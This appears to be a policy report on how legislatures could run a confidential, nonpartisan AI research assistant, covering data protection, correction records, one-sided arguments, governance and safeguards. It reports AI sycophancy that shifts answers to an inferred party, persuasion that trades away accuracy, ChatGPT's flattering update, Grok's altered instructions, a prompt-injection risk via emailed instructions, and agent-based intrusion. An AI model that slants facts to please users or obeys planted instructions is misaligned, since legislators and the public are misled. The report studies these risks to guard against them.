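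The House reversed the Copilot decision a year later. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that staff would get a chatbot with "heightened legal and data protections" and up to 6,000 licences for a year. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) called it a pilot. The House's stated objection had been about where the data went. The Department of the Interior's AI policy (2026) addresses this concern with the term "trust boundary", and defines a data leak as sharing or processing data outside the approved boundary, whichever model does the processing.

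The Senate allowed three chatbots in 2023, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it created two tiers, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data. In March 2026 it approved the first tools for official data: Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* noted that neither the framework nor a list of approved tools is public. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* printed the notice to staff. According to the notice, Copilot Chat receives only what a user puts in a prompt, doesn't search drives or email by itself, and keeps the data within Microsoft's government cloud. The notice includes no such statements about the other two tools.

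The House and Senate differ most on what an AI tool may open by itself. In the House, a limited number of staff in each office can use a version of Copilot that syncs with email and stored files. The Senate prohibits tools with that kind of independent access, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) also reported that Senate offices may not use the more advanced tools.

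The Senate has good reason to be cautious, even though its caution denies staff some useful software. An assistant connected to an office mailbox can leak years of email, while a chatbot that sees only an aide's question can leak only that question. An outsider could try to cause a leak from the mailbox by emailing the office a message with instructions hidden in it. A legislative research assistant can do most of its work from public documents, so it rarely needs the mailbox.

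The rules are also hard to apply to questions. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, says staff should not give AI tools unpublished draft bills or "internal strategic discussions or sensitive political information." The aide's question about the seawall contains no draft and no personal data, but it is sensitive political information. Read strictly, the template would forbid the requests for which members most need a confidential service.

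Many staff don't know what is allowed. Wilson testified in March 2026 that aides said so in every training session, and that the House's security reviews took too long for software that changes every few months. According to an explanation published by AEI, technical staff haven't given a clear answer because they want members to decide what they are comfortable with in their own offices. Leaving the decision to members respects their independence, but an aide with a deadline and no clear answer may paste the question into a free chatbot on a personal phone, where none of the chamber's protections apply.

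### Two intrusions

In November 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) confirmed that someone had hacked its systems. CBO's network holds private communications with lawmakers and staff about legislation, including on national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025). eSecurity Planet's *Congressional Budget Office Hit by Cyberattack During Shutdown* reported that the Senate Sergeant at Arms had warned offices that their emails with CBO might have been exposed and that hackers might use them to write convincing fake messages. None of these accounts identifies what the hackers took or any request they read.

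Mediaite's *Congressional Budget Office Reportedly Hacked By Foreign Entity*, citing the Washington Post, reported that some congressional offices had generally stopped emailing CBO, even though officials thought they had caught the intrusion early. Confidentiality rules exist to prevent this loss of communication.

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents got in through other companies' software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. The headline of Monakhova's Russian-language *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic* also mentions customers' personal data. Anthropic said the agents did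 not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. If that is right, the aide's question would have been safe, because the conversations were in better-defended systems. But business systems can hold a legislature's secrets too. An aide who complains to a provider about a bad answer may paste in the question that produced it. Staff should use an invented example instead, and the contract should cover support messages and meeting transcripts as well as conversations.

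### What each design protects

A legislature can choose among several protections, and most of them work together.

| Design | What it prevents | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No training on requests | A later model repeating the text | Everything the provider stores |
| No retention by the provider | Later theft or subpoena of the provider's copy | The text while the model works on it, and any copy the service keeps |
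| Separate storage for each office, with its own key | One office reading another's requests, or one stolen key opening them all | The text on its way through the model, and the office's own devices |
| A model run by the legislature | An outside company seeing the text | Everything, if an intruder or an administrator gets into the legislature's servers |

A promise not to train on requests is the weakest of these, although providers commonly advertise it for their business versions. Under that promise, the provider can still keep the aide's question for years.

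For most requests, the better choice is probably a commercial model that doesn't train on or retain what offices send it, and that stores each office's data separately. CRS has asked for money towards a confidential model, but running a model in-house doesn't guarantee privacy. CBO's emails were on a legislative office's own network. A legislature that runs its own model also takes over all the work of defending it, often with fewer security engineers than a large provider has. An in-house model makes more sense for work that must not leave the building, provided that it passes the same accuracy tests.

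A provider that deletes everything can't investigate misuse afterwards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This kind of monitoring could suit a legislature, but the legislature should know what sets off an alert and who sees it. The monitoring won't find political slant, which shows up only when someone compares many answers.

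### Records that catch errors without naming offices

A service that keeps no records can't warn 40 offices that they all received the same wrong figure, or find out whether it gives one party worse answers than another. But neither task requires a central list of who asked what.

Corrections could work like this:

1. Each time the assistant answers, it creates a random number. The service stores this number with the date, the model version and the passages the answer cited. It does not store the question, the answer or the office.
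2. The office's own storage keeps the same number with the full conversation, under a key that only the office has. The software deletes the conversation after 30 days unless the office chooses to keep it, and the number after two years.
3. When an analyst finds that a passage was out of date, the service looks up the numbers of all the answers that cited it and sends the whole list to every office.
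4. Each office's software compares the list with its own numbers. If one matches, the aide sees a correction. The service never learns which offices had a match.

The correction has to explain the error in full, because the office may have deleted the conversation by then.

The scheme is not perfectly anonymous. An answer that cites three documents on the Port Harris seawall probably went to one of three offices, so only a few named staff should have access to the central record. The record should include the date of each answer but not the time, because someone could match the exact time to the network log and find the office. If traffic is like CRS's 76,000 requests a year, the date alone only narrows an answer down to one of about 300 on a typical working day.

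Checking the assistant for slant requires little confidential data. The paired tests described earlier use invented requests, so they reveal nothing about any member, but analysts may not think of the questions offices really ask. The service should also have reviewers read a small random sample of real conversations, perhaps 1%, which the office's software would send them without the office's name. The reviewers would grade each answer, add the result to a running total for the office's party, and delete the text. At CRS's volume, they would read about 760 conversations a year, enough to detect a large gap between the parties' error rates but not a small one. Outside auditors could work from the invented requests and the totals.

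Some members will object to anyone reading their questions, although CRS analysts already read every request they answer, and a 1% sample would include only one or two a year from a typical member's office. Reviewers should be under the same confidentiality rules as analysts. They should also delete the text as soon as they have graded it, because a stored archive is a greater danger than a reader. An analyst can disclose only the requests they have handled, while a leaked archive could expose every office at once.

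An aide should also be able to keep a conversation out of the sample with one click. The most sensitive questions would go unchecked, and the assistant might do worse on those than on routine ones. The service should publish how often each party's offices use the option, since results that leave out half of one party's questions are poor evidence that both parties get equally good answers.

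## Should every member get the same answer, even when asking for one side's case?

Because research services keep requests confidential, two offices from opposite parties can ask about the same bill without seeing each other's answers. Both offices should get the same facts, estimates and uncertainties. If one wants the case for the bill and the other wants the case against it, the assistant can write both, as human researchers do in some parliaments. The danger is that it will also adjust the facts to suit whoever is asking.

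### What research services will write

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Speechwriting Resources* (2024), CRS policy guidelines prohibit writing speeches for Congress, though staff can help with background research. CRS does offer congressional staff a guide, *Speechwriting in Perspective*, which covers methods of persuasion and advises speechwriters to learn how their member talks. According to IFLA's working group, research services usually avoid writing speeches because it could look political, so they supply the facts and leave the tone and outlook to the member's office.

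Researchers at Westminster have more freedom when they work in confidence. Under the House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017), a researcher can give an MP only the arguments for a policy if the MP wants that, though it may be wise to add counter-arguments to prepare the MP for debate. Because the MP may pass the document to the media, the researcher must always state the question and either base the content on fact or attribute it clearly, so that nobody thinks the researcher shares the MP's views. The Library also helps MPs' staff prepare speeches and media appearances by answering their questions, according to w4mp's *Guides to Commons Library Services*, which is written for those staff.

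Australia's Parliamentary Library has the most explicit rule. Under the Department of Parliamentary Services' *Responses to client requests* (2012), staff may have to write advice that is "not balanced", such as arguments for one position or an analysis based on the member's assumptions. The work must still be accurate, sourced and impartial. If the researcher thinks the member's approach has serious problems, the reply should explain them and, if possible, suggest a better approach.

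| Service | What it will write | What goes with it | What it won't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | Background research for speeches | Nothing extra, since the member's office writes the speech | Write speeches |
| House of Commons Library | Arguments for one side, in confidence | The question asked, and sources for claims that aren't plain fact | Suggest that it shares the MP's views, or help with a personal business |
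| Australian Parliamentary Library | Arguments for one side, or analysis based on the member's assumptions | The request, the sources, the assumptions and any serious concerns | Support private interests or study |

Australia also has a small exception for speeches. Under the Parliamentary Library's *Statement of Client Services* (2024), presiding officers may ask for help with speeches to visiting delegations, and such speeches are unlikely to be partisan.

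A research service can be impartial even when a memo it writes is unbalanced. The memo may present only the case for a bill, as long as the service would write an equally good memo against the bill for the next caller.

Committee staff at Westminster go further, since their job under the handbook is to help a committee present its views as effectively as possible, even if those views appear to contradict the evidence. That is defensible because the committee publishes the report under its own name. An assistant shouldn't copy this rule, because an aide may mistake what it writes for research and believe it.

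### How models adapt to the person asking

Human researchers adapt their answers too. The House of Commons Library handbook recommends checking an MP's biography and earlier speeches before starting, so that the answer suits what the MP already knows. But a model may also change the substance. A request for "the case against the death tax" probably comes from a Republican office, since Republicans often call the estate tax that. A sycophantic model, which tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear, may then give the office a more conservative answer even to a factual question.

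Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two causes of this. A model can follow an opinion that the user has expressed, or it can guess the user's opinion from a political label. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right. In one, stricter air-quality standards led to a 22% increase in new renewable energy investment and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models commented on each item in up to 200 words under four conditions:

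- with no information about the user
- with a description of the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives"
- with a first-person opinion from the user
- with both

Three AI judges scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The shift is the score with information about the user minus the score without it. Because the news item stayed the same, any shift came from that information.

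Some models reacted more to opinions and others more to labels, so testing a model's reaction to one doesn't predict its reaction to the other. When a user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The size of the combined effect is uncertain because the judges' agreement on it ranged from weak to fairly strong (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.76).

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own, to see whether it would make them resist the user's influence. The persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user then moved it. Telling an assistant to be a centrist is therefore unlikely to stop it from following each office to the left or right. The experiment did not test a more specific instruction, such as "give every user the same facts."

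The political label was in the system prompt, which is also where a legislature might store a profile of each office so that aides don't have to introduce themselves. The models were instructed not to mention the label. An aide reading such an answer could not know that the profile had affected it.

This is good evidence that models change which side they favor, but weaker evidence that they change the facts they give. The prompt asked for an opinion, and a commentator can stress the 12% to one reader and the 22% to another without saying anything false. The models were also mostly small, cheap or a year old, and ran with as little reasoning as possible. Still, an aide who never hears about the 22% has been misled, and is less likely to notice the omission than a false statement.

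Leaving out the profile may not be enough to get a neutral answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that tests of political slant partly measure a model's guess about who is asking. One of its experiments tested whether models given no information about the asker assume that the asker wants the Democratic answer. The models answered 30 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, under six conditions. The possibility of such an assumption is one more reason to test with each party named as well.

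### Does a one-sided answer change minds?

An aide who asks for one side's case may come to believe it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., Science, December 2025) describes experiments in which 19 models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Talking with a model changed people's views more than reading a short message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

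Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people, since a model that tries to make as many factual claims as possible may run out of true ones.

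This makes "make it as persuasive as you can" a risky instruction for an assistant, even from an aide who wants only true arguments. Accuracy may also suffer more on one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature the same month, Lin and colleagues had models argue for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. If the same happened with bills, conservative offices would get less accurate material than progressive ones, and opponents could correct their members in the chamber. A service should check the accuracy of its arguments separately for each side, since an average would hide the difference.

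Both studies tested members of the public, using models instructed to persuade them. No published experiment seems to have measured whether an AI model changes the views of legislators or their staff. Such research would be hard in Congress, where, according to First Branch Forecast, staff are discouraged from answering surveys and hardly anyone has observed how they do research. The effect could be smaller than on the public, because aides hear from lobbyists all day and often know the subject. It could also be larger, because they are in a hurry and have reason to trust a service known for impartiality.

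The handbook's advice to include counter-arguments was meant to help MPs in debate. These experiments suggest another reason to include them, which is that an aide who asked for only one side's case should still see enough of the other to notice if that case is weak.

### Two offices, one bill

The invented bill, for example, would cut small towns' share of the cost of an evacuation tower from 25% to 15%. If a tower costs $4 million and the federal fund has $102 million a year, a town's share would fall from $1 million to $600,000 per tower. The federal share would rise from $3 million to $3.4 million, so the fund could cover the federal share of 30 towers a year instead of 34.

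Whether the bill would get more towers built depends on how many towns apply. If towns already use up the fund, the bill would mean four fewer towers a year. If only 20 towns apply because the others can't afford their share, the bill could raise that to as many as 30. In this example, nobody has published the number of applications.

One office asks for the case for the bill, and an office of the other party asks for the case against it.

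| Part of the answer | Office that supports the bill | Office that opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a town | Falls from $1 million to $600,000 | Same |
| Towers the fund can pay for | 34 a year now, 30 under the bill | Same |
| Evidence | One study of a similar grant found that more small towns applied | Same |
| Main uncertainty | Whether towns already use up the fund | Same |
| Requested argument | "A town of 2,000 people would save $400,000. If cost is what stops towns from applying, more of them will get a tower." | "Every tower would use more federal money. If the fund is already fully used, four fewer towns a year will get one." |
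| Likely reply | The fund would pay for fewer towers | Many small towns can't afford a tower now |
| Local detail | Towns in the member's district | Towns in the member's district |

The first four rows must match, including the uncertainty. The word "if" matters in both arguments, and a sycophantic model would probably drop it first. Without it, one office would tell the chamber that the bill will lead to more towers and the other that it will lead to fewer, and both would cite the same nonpartisan assistant.

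The last three rows can differ, as can the order of the facts and how much space each gets. An office can also supply its own assumption, as the Australian rule allows. If the opposing office asks the assistant to assume that towns use the whole fund, the assistant can say without qualification that four fewer towns a year would get a tower, as long as it labels the assumption as the office's.

To keep the facts the same, the assistant should write them before it knows which side the office wants:

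1. It prepares a fact sheet on the bill using only the bill and its sources. It doesn't see the office's profile or the wording of the request.
2. It writes the requested argument from the fact sheet and doesn't add new facts, apart from local ones with their own sources.
3. Software checks that every figure in the argument matches the sheet. A separate model checks that no uncertainty has disappeared.
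4. The office gets both, under a line such as "You asked for arguments in favour of this bill. This is not an assessment of it."

If the aide then asks whether the argument is any good, the assistant should stop arguing and give the same assessment it would give the other office. An aide preparing a member for debate needs to know which claim an opponent will attack first.

Sometimes the requested argument is false. Dickson's slides on the Commons Library's work quote a claim that there was no evidence that man-made CO2 would change the climate. They set it beside a report, approved by governments including Russia's and Saudi Arabia's, that called human influence "unequivocal". If an MP wants to use the false claim against a climate bill, the assistant shouldn't write it as fact. It could explain why it is wrong and offer a better argument for the same vote, perhaps that the bill costs too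 much for the emissions it would prevent. Penny Young, then the Commons Librarian, wrote in *How to use the Commons library* (Young, 2020) that the Library sometimes publishes things MPs "might not want to hear".

### Should a public assistant argue at all?

One position is that an assistant paid for by taxpayers should provide only balanced analysis. An assistant could write thousands of one-sided memos a day, far more than a human researcher, and some would end up in the press with the legislature's name on them. Even a well-sourced memo looks bad when a newspaper prints only the half that attacks the other party. Refusing to write one-sided memos also makes it clear to members that the argument is their own work.

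The other position is that members are advocates, and voters elect them to argue for things. First Branch Forecast lists confirming an opinion and making a public communication among the reasons staff look for information. If the official assistant refuses, staff can turn to the commercial chatbots they already use. Some of these now have official approval, but approval doesn't give an aide the shared fact sheet or the counter-arguments.

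The claim that refusals drive members away is plausible but untested. CRS refuses to write speeches and still answers tens of thousands of requests a year. But when CRS made that rule, aides who were refused had to write the speech themselves. Now they can paste CRS's research into a chatbot, which may drop the "if" from the argument about the towers.

On balance, the assistant should write arguments for either side when an office asks, because two parliaments' research services already allow this and it keeps the facts open to checking. It should not write finished speeches, press releases or attacks on named opponents. Those need the member's own tone and outlook, and a partisan speech from the official assistant would reduce trust in it more than a labeled argument with sources would. The assistant should not write campaign material either, since the service exists for parliamentary work.

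The assistant can still help with the speech after somebody else has written it. The Commons Library's confidential service includes fact-checking, according to w4mp, and an assistant could do the same for any draft, whether an aide or a commercial chatbot wrote it. It would compare the draft with the fact sheet and point out, for example, that "this bill will build more towers" is true only if the fund has money left over. The member could ignore the correction, and the other party's office would get the same correction for "this bill will build fewer towers".

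## Who should control the assistant, and what protects it from pressure?

An assistant will give both parties the same facts only as long as nobody with power over it decides otherwise. Party leaders, managers and the company that supplies the model may want particular answers. The safest arrangement is probably a commercial model that runs under the legislature's published instructions, which only a cross-party board can change. Human research services have had similar protections, some of which failed.

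### OTA's evenly split board

OTA answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The director was a nonvoting member. According to the Congressional Research Service, the board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Committee chairs requested most of the studies. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* adds that OTA required the consent of the committee's senior minority member, and that the board then had to approve the study.

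The even split kept either party from outvoting the other, but it didn't stop individual board members from using the office. In the early years, several placed their own staff there. In May 1977 the first director, Emilio Daddario, abruptly resigned. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that its chair, Senator Edward Kennedy, had turned OTA into a "one-man operation". Press reports claimed that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to make room for an aide, which both men denied. The next director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring. He recalled that when a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, he replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation.

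OTA's reputation then improved. In 1991, a joint project of a conservative and a centre-left think tank described it as "considered highly credible by members of both parties", according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*.

OTA's most damaging dispute was over President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In April 1984 it published a paper by an outside physicist, who thought a working shield too unlikely to guide national policy. The paper had not gone through OTA's usual advisory panel. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of bias and was especially critical of work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. The director asked three analysts to check the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA's two later reports, in 1985 and 1988, were more thorough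 and largely supported the paper's pessimistic conclusion, but OTA had given its critics a fair complaint by skipping its normal procedure.

### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. OTA closed on September 29, 1995. It cost about $20 million a year, roughly 1% of the congressional budget, so closing it saved little. The New Atlantis argues that abolishing a whole agency made the promise look serious. That explains why the new leaders wanted to close an agency, but not why they chose OTA.

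One reason they gave was that OTA was slow. Its reports typically took 18 to 24 months, and Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that many arrived after Congress had decided. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the spending bill, argued that other agencies could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". But one of the substitutes he suggested, the National Academy of Sciences, was often slower than OTA.

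Many leading Republicans also thought OTA was too liberal, and some still resented the missile reports. Because they rarely said so in public, it is hard to tell how much these views mattered.

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who wrote a history of OTA, thought its position in Congress was weak because its contribution to policy was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". The Cato Unbound essay that quotes him adds that neutrality had left OTA with few enemies but no group to fight for it, and suggests that it might have survived by leaning towards one party.

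That suggestion is doubtful. Democrats had controlled the House for four decades, so a partisan OTA would most likely have favored them, and the new majority would have had a better reason to close it. A stronger explanation is that too few members used OTA. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and the many newly elected members hardly knew it existed. CRS, which answers questions from every office, lost staff in the same round of cuts but survived.

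The board could not save OTA. The House did not formally appoint its members that year, so the senators continued without them. According to a Senate committee report, the House adopted an amendment to move OTA's work to CRS, but the committee rejected the idea because it thought the merger would harm CRS. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the board still legally exists.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has less direct control over its analysts. Since 1990 a research institute in Karlsruhe has run its technology assessment office, TAB, under renewable contracts that normally last five years. Each parliamentary group names one member to a panel that helps choose the subjects and usually decides by consensus. The institute employs the researchers, so a majority that dislikes a report can't dismiss its author. The majority can still decline to renew the contract, and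 consensus may let one group block an awkward subject. But TAB has continued through several changes of government.

### Independence on paper

CRS has a stronger legal guarantee of independence than OTA had. Under the U.S. Code, the Librarian of Congress must give it "complete research independence" and as much administrative independence as is practicable. But the same section lets the Librarian appoint the CRS director, after consulting a joint committee of Congress, and approve CRS's budget request. Before 1985, the Librarian only had to forward a request that the director had prepared separately.

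This matters because the president nominates the Librarian. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, and tried to install Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as a temporary replacement. The Week's *Senate rejects Trump's Library of Congress takeover* relayed a warning from the Associated Press that a Librarian could see lawmakers' confidential requests to CRS and pass them on. *A Power Grab at the Library of Congress*, from the government watchdog POGO, raised the same concern but described CRS as "somewhat insulated" from the Librarian. Senate Republican leader John Thune told the administration it had to consult Congress. Robert Newlen, who had worked at the Library for more than 40 years, took charge instead, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.S. Executive and Legislative Branches Battle at the LoC* (2025).

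The wider dispute over the Library continued into 2026. On June 8 the House passed a bill to take over the power to appoint the Librarian (Roll Call, *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*, 2026). Later that month the Supreme Court refused, for now, to let the president remove the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library (CBS News, *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, 2026).

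If the Library hosted an assistant, the head of the Library might be able to order a change to the assistant's instructions or open its records. A general promise of research independence may not prevent either. A law that sets up an assistant should therefore specify who can change its instructions and who can read its records.

### Two careers at CRS

Louis Fisher, who had objected to CRS's neutrality policy in 2004, got into trouble again two years later over a press interview. Government Executive's *Muzzling a Researcher* (2006) repeats his remark that people can do "really awful things" inside agencies without consequences. He was arguing that whistleblowers had been worse off since 2001 because Congress and the courts had deferred too much to the executive branch.

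Three days after the article appeared, Fisher's supervisor, Robert Dilger, gave him a critical memo. History News Network's *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*, which reprints part of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes its warning that readers would think his work "cannot be presumed to be balanced". Dilger added that CRS had counselled Fisher about such conduct many times. Senior officials denied punishing criticism of the White House and said they were protecting CRS's reputation. Fisher replied that the memo lacked balance and asked for a new supervisor. According to First Branch Forecast, the director apparently told him to apologise or lose his job.

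On March 6, 2006, the Library moved Fisher from CRS to its Law Library. In his statement to the Committee on House Administration, Fisher recalled that the Law Librarian wanted him to keep taking positions, and that he testified to congressional committees eleven times in his five years there. The Law Library also served members of both parties, so its experience weakens the claim that an analyst who takes public positions can't be useful to Congress. It doesn't refute the claim, because CRS handles far more requests and has more trust to lose.

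Morris Davis, a retired Air Force colonel, had been the chief prosecutor at the Guantánamo military commissions, which try terrorism suspects, and became a public critic of them after resigning in 2007. CRS hired him in December 2008 to manage nearly 100 people in its foreign affairs and defence division. In November 2009 he published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal and a letter in the Washington Post about how to prosecute detainees. Neither piece mentioned CRS. Ten days later CRS's director told him he would lose his job.

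The Library said that Davis had broken the CRS policy on outside speaking and writing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Col. Davis Loses on Appeal*. It later gave fuller reasons in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Davis v. Billington* (2014) sets them beside Davis's replies:

| The Library's reason | Davis's reply |
|---|---|
| The problem was poor professional judgement, including how he told his superiors about the articles, and not his opinions. | This was a pretext. |
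| The articles cast doubt on his commitment to objectivity. | Other Library staff had published opinion pieces and kept their jobs. One CRS analyst's 1996 article urged readers to act and had no disclaimer. |
| Colleagues no longer trusted him. One manager told her lawyers not to seek his help, in case it tainted their work. | Nobody complained to him at the time, and he went on attending the same meetings. |
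| His job included detainee issues. | A former colleague testified that nobody in the division had formal responsibility for Guantánamo. |

The judge found too many disputed facts to rule for either side. The Library's second reason is its best, because a manager who oversees 100 analysts affects more reports than a single analyst. But if CRS let other staff publish similar articles, Davis could not have known which articles were allowed.

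Davis also had little legal protection. Library staff cannot use the federal civil service law's complaint process for prohibited personnel practices, and the court ruled that he could not recover lost pay. The case ended in May 2016, when the Library paid him $100,000 and corrected his record to show that it had not dismissed him for cause, according to *Davis v. Billington* from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him. By then, CRS's other analysts had had more than six years to see how little protection he had.

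### What an assistant makes easier

A provider can change a model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A legislature using ChatGPT for research that week would have had a more sycophantic assistant without choosing the change.

A few lines of instructions can also alter every answer. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them from then on. Users noticed because the answers were so strange. An instruction telling a legislature's assistant to call evacuation towers "unproven" would be much harder to notice, because each office would see only its own answer and "unproven" sounds like something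 a careful researcher would write.

A manager who wanted CRS to slant its work on evacuation towers would have to persuade or overrule the analysts who cover them. The analysts might refuse, complain to a member of Congress or go to the press. Fisher wrote to the director, and Senator Robert Byrd defended him in public. Davis sued. Neither man got his job at CRS back, but Congress and the public learned what had happened because of these protests. A language model will usually follow a new instruction without telling anyone, so the legislature has to assign particular people to notice and object.

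### The executive branch's rules on bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms, the company pays for removing the model.

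That December the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, told them what to request from vendors. The list included an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

The order covers executive agencies, so it does not bind the House or the Senate. It should not bind the Library either, since an appeals court in the Davis case described it as a non-executive agency. But the order can affect Congress indirectly. Companies sell much the same models to both branches, so a company that retrains a model to keep its executive contracts may deliver the retrained version to Congress too. A congressional office that used a platform run by an executive agency would also get whatever that agency had chosen.

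The truth-seeking principle is close to what a good research service already does, and a legislature could use similar wording in its own contracts. The neutrality principle is less suitable because the only dogma it names is one that conservatives oppose. Executive agencies also decide whether a model complies, so if Congress accepted their approval as proof of neutrality, it would let the branch it oversees define bias.

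### Who should run it

First Branch Forecast asks whether the legislative branch should own its AI tools or can leave them with the big AI companies. As a middle course, the legislature could rent the model but control everything around it.

| | Commercial product | Commercial model under the legislature's instructions | Model the legislature runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Licences and some training | Usage fees, plus staff to write instructions and run tests | The same staff, plus computers, engineers and security |
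| Quality | Strong general models, but little control over sources | The same models, working from the legislature's chosen documents | Probably behind the best commercial models |
| Independence | The provider writes most of the instructions and decides when they change | The legislature controls the instructions, but the provider's training still affects answers | No outside company can change it, but the legislature's own officials can |
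| Dependence on one supplier | High | Moderate, and lower if a second model is ready | Low from day to day, though somebody else probably trained the model |

The middle course costs less than it may seem. If each of CRS's 76,000 annual requests cost a dollar in model fees, the total would be $76,000. The five data scientists CRS has asked for would cost $1.21 million. Most of the money would go to people who can test the assistant, and a legislature that runs its own model needs them too.

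Running its own model would protect a legislature from a company's sudden changes, but it would leave the model more exposed to pressure from inside, because the people who maintain it would work for the legislature's leaders. Congress closed OTA, and CRS managers disciplined Fisher and Davis. A commercial provider has at least some reason to resist such pressure, because it could lose customers in either party.

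For most legislatures the middle course is best. The service should keep its instructions, documents and test questions in a form that works with any model, and check every year that a second company's model passes the same tests. If the first provider raises its price, changes its policies or falls out with the government, the service can switch in days. A small parliament that can't afford testers may have to accept a commercial product, but it should at least share test results with other parliaments that use the same one.

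### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Abuse it would stop |
|---|---|
| Cross-party board | The majority rewriting the assistant's rules alone |
| Published instructions | An official adding a hidden slant |
| Record of changes | Someone altering a rule before a vote and restoring it afterwards |
| Fixed model version | A provider changing the answers without notice |
| Complaints route open to every party | Managers acting only on complaints from powerful members |
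| Outside audits | The service or the provider hiding bad results |

**The board** should have equal numbers from the two main parties, and a change to the assistant's instructions should need a majority of each party's members. In a parliament with many parties, each group could have one seat, and changes could require a large majority, set so that no single group has a veto. If the board can't agree, the existing instructions stay in force. The head of the service should be able to switch the assistant off or return to the last approved version without waiting for a vote, but should not be able to add instructions.

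OTA's history also suggests that board members should have no say in hiring and no access to other offices' requests, and that they should keep their seats until their leaders name replacements, so that the board still works if one chamber appoints nobody.

The service should publish the assistant's instructions, including the full text it receives before each conversation, and a list of the documents it can search. The list matters because someone could slant the answers on evacuation towers by removing the one favourable study from the collection, without changing the instructions. Publication won't reveal a slant that comes from the model's training, so the service still has to run the paired tests.

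Each entry in the record of changes should give the old and new wording, the date, the reason, who proposed and approved the change, and the test results before and after. For example, an entry might read: "March 3. Removed the rule that every option table must include current plans. Reason: shorter answers." A minority member who saw that a week before a vote on a new programme would know to ask why the tables no longer had to include current plans. The system should automatically send a copy of each entry to both parties' leaders, so that nobody can quietly edit the record later.

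The service should require the provider by contract to keep the approved model version running, and should check that it does. Staff could send the model the same 50 questions every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. The wording will vary by chance, so staff should look for changes in facts, refusals and the arguments given for each side. Providers eventually retire old versions, which is another reason to have a second model ready.

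**Complaints.** Any member's office should be able to challenge an answer, and someone who did not write the assistant's instructions should investigate. The service should publish the result of the investigation without naming the office. Unless the answer contains a clear factual error, the assistant should keep giving it during the review. Otherwise a complaint could suppress an inconvenient finding until after an election, as happened with the withdrawn tax report. The number of complaints should not affect the decision, because one party could easily organise a hundred.

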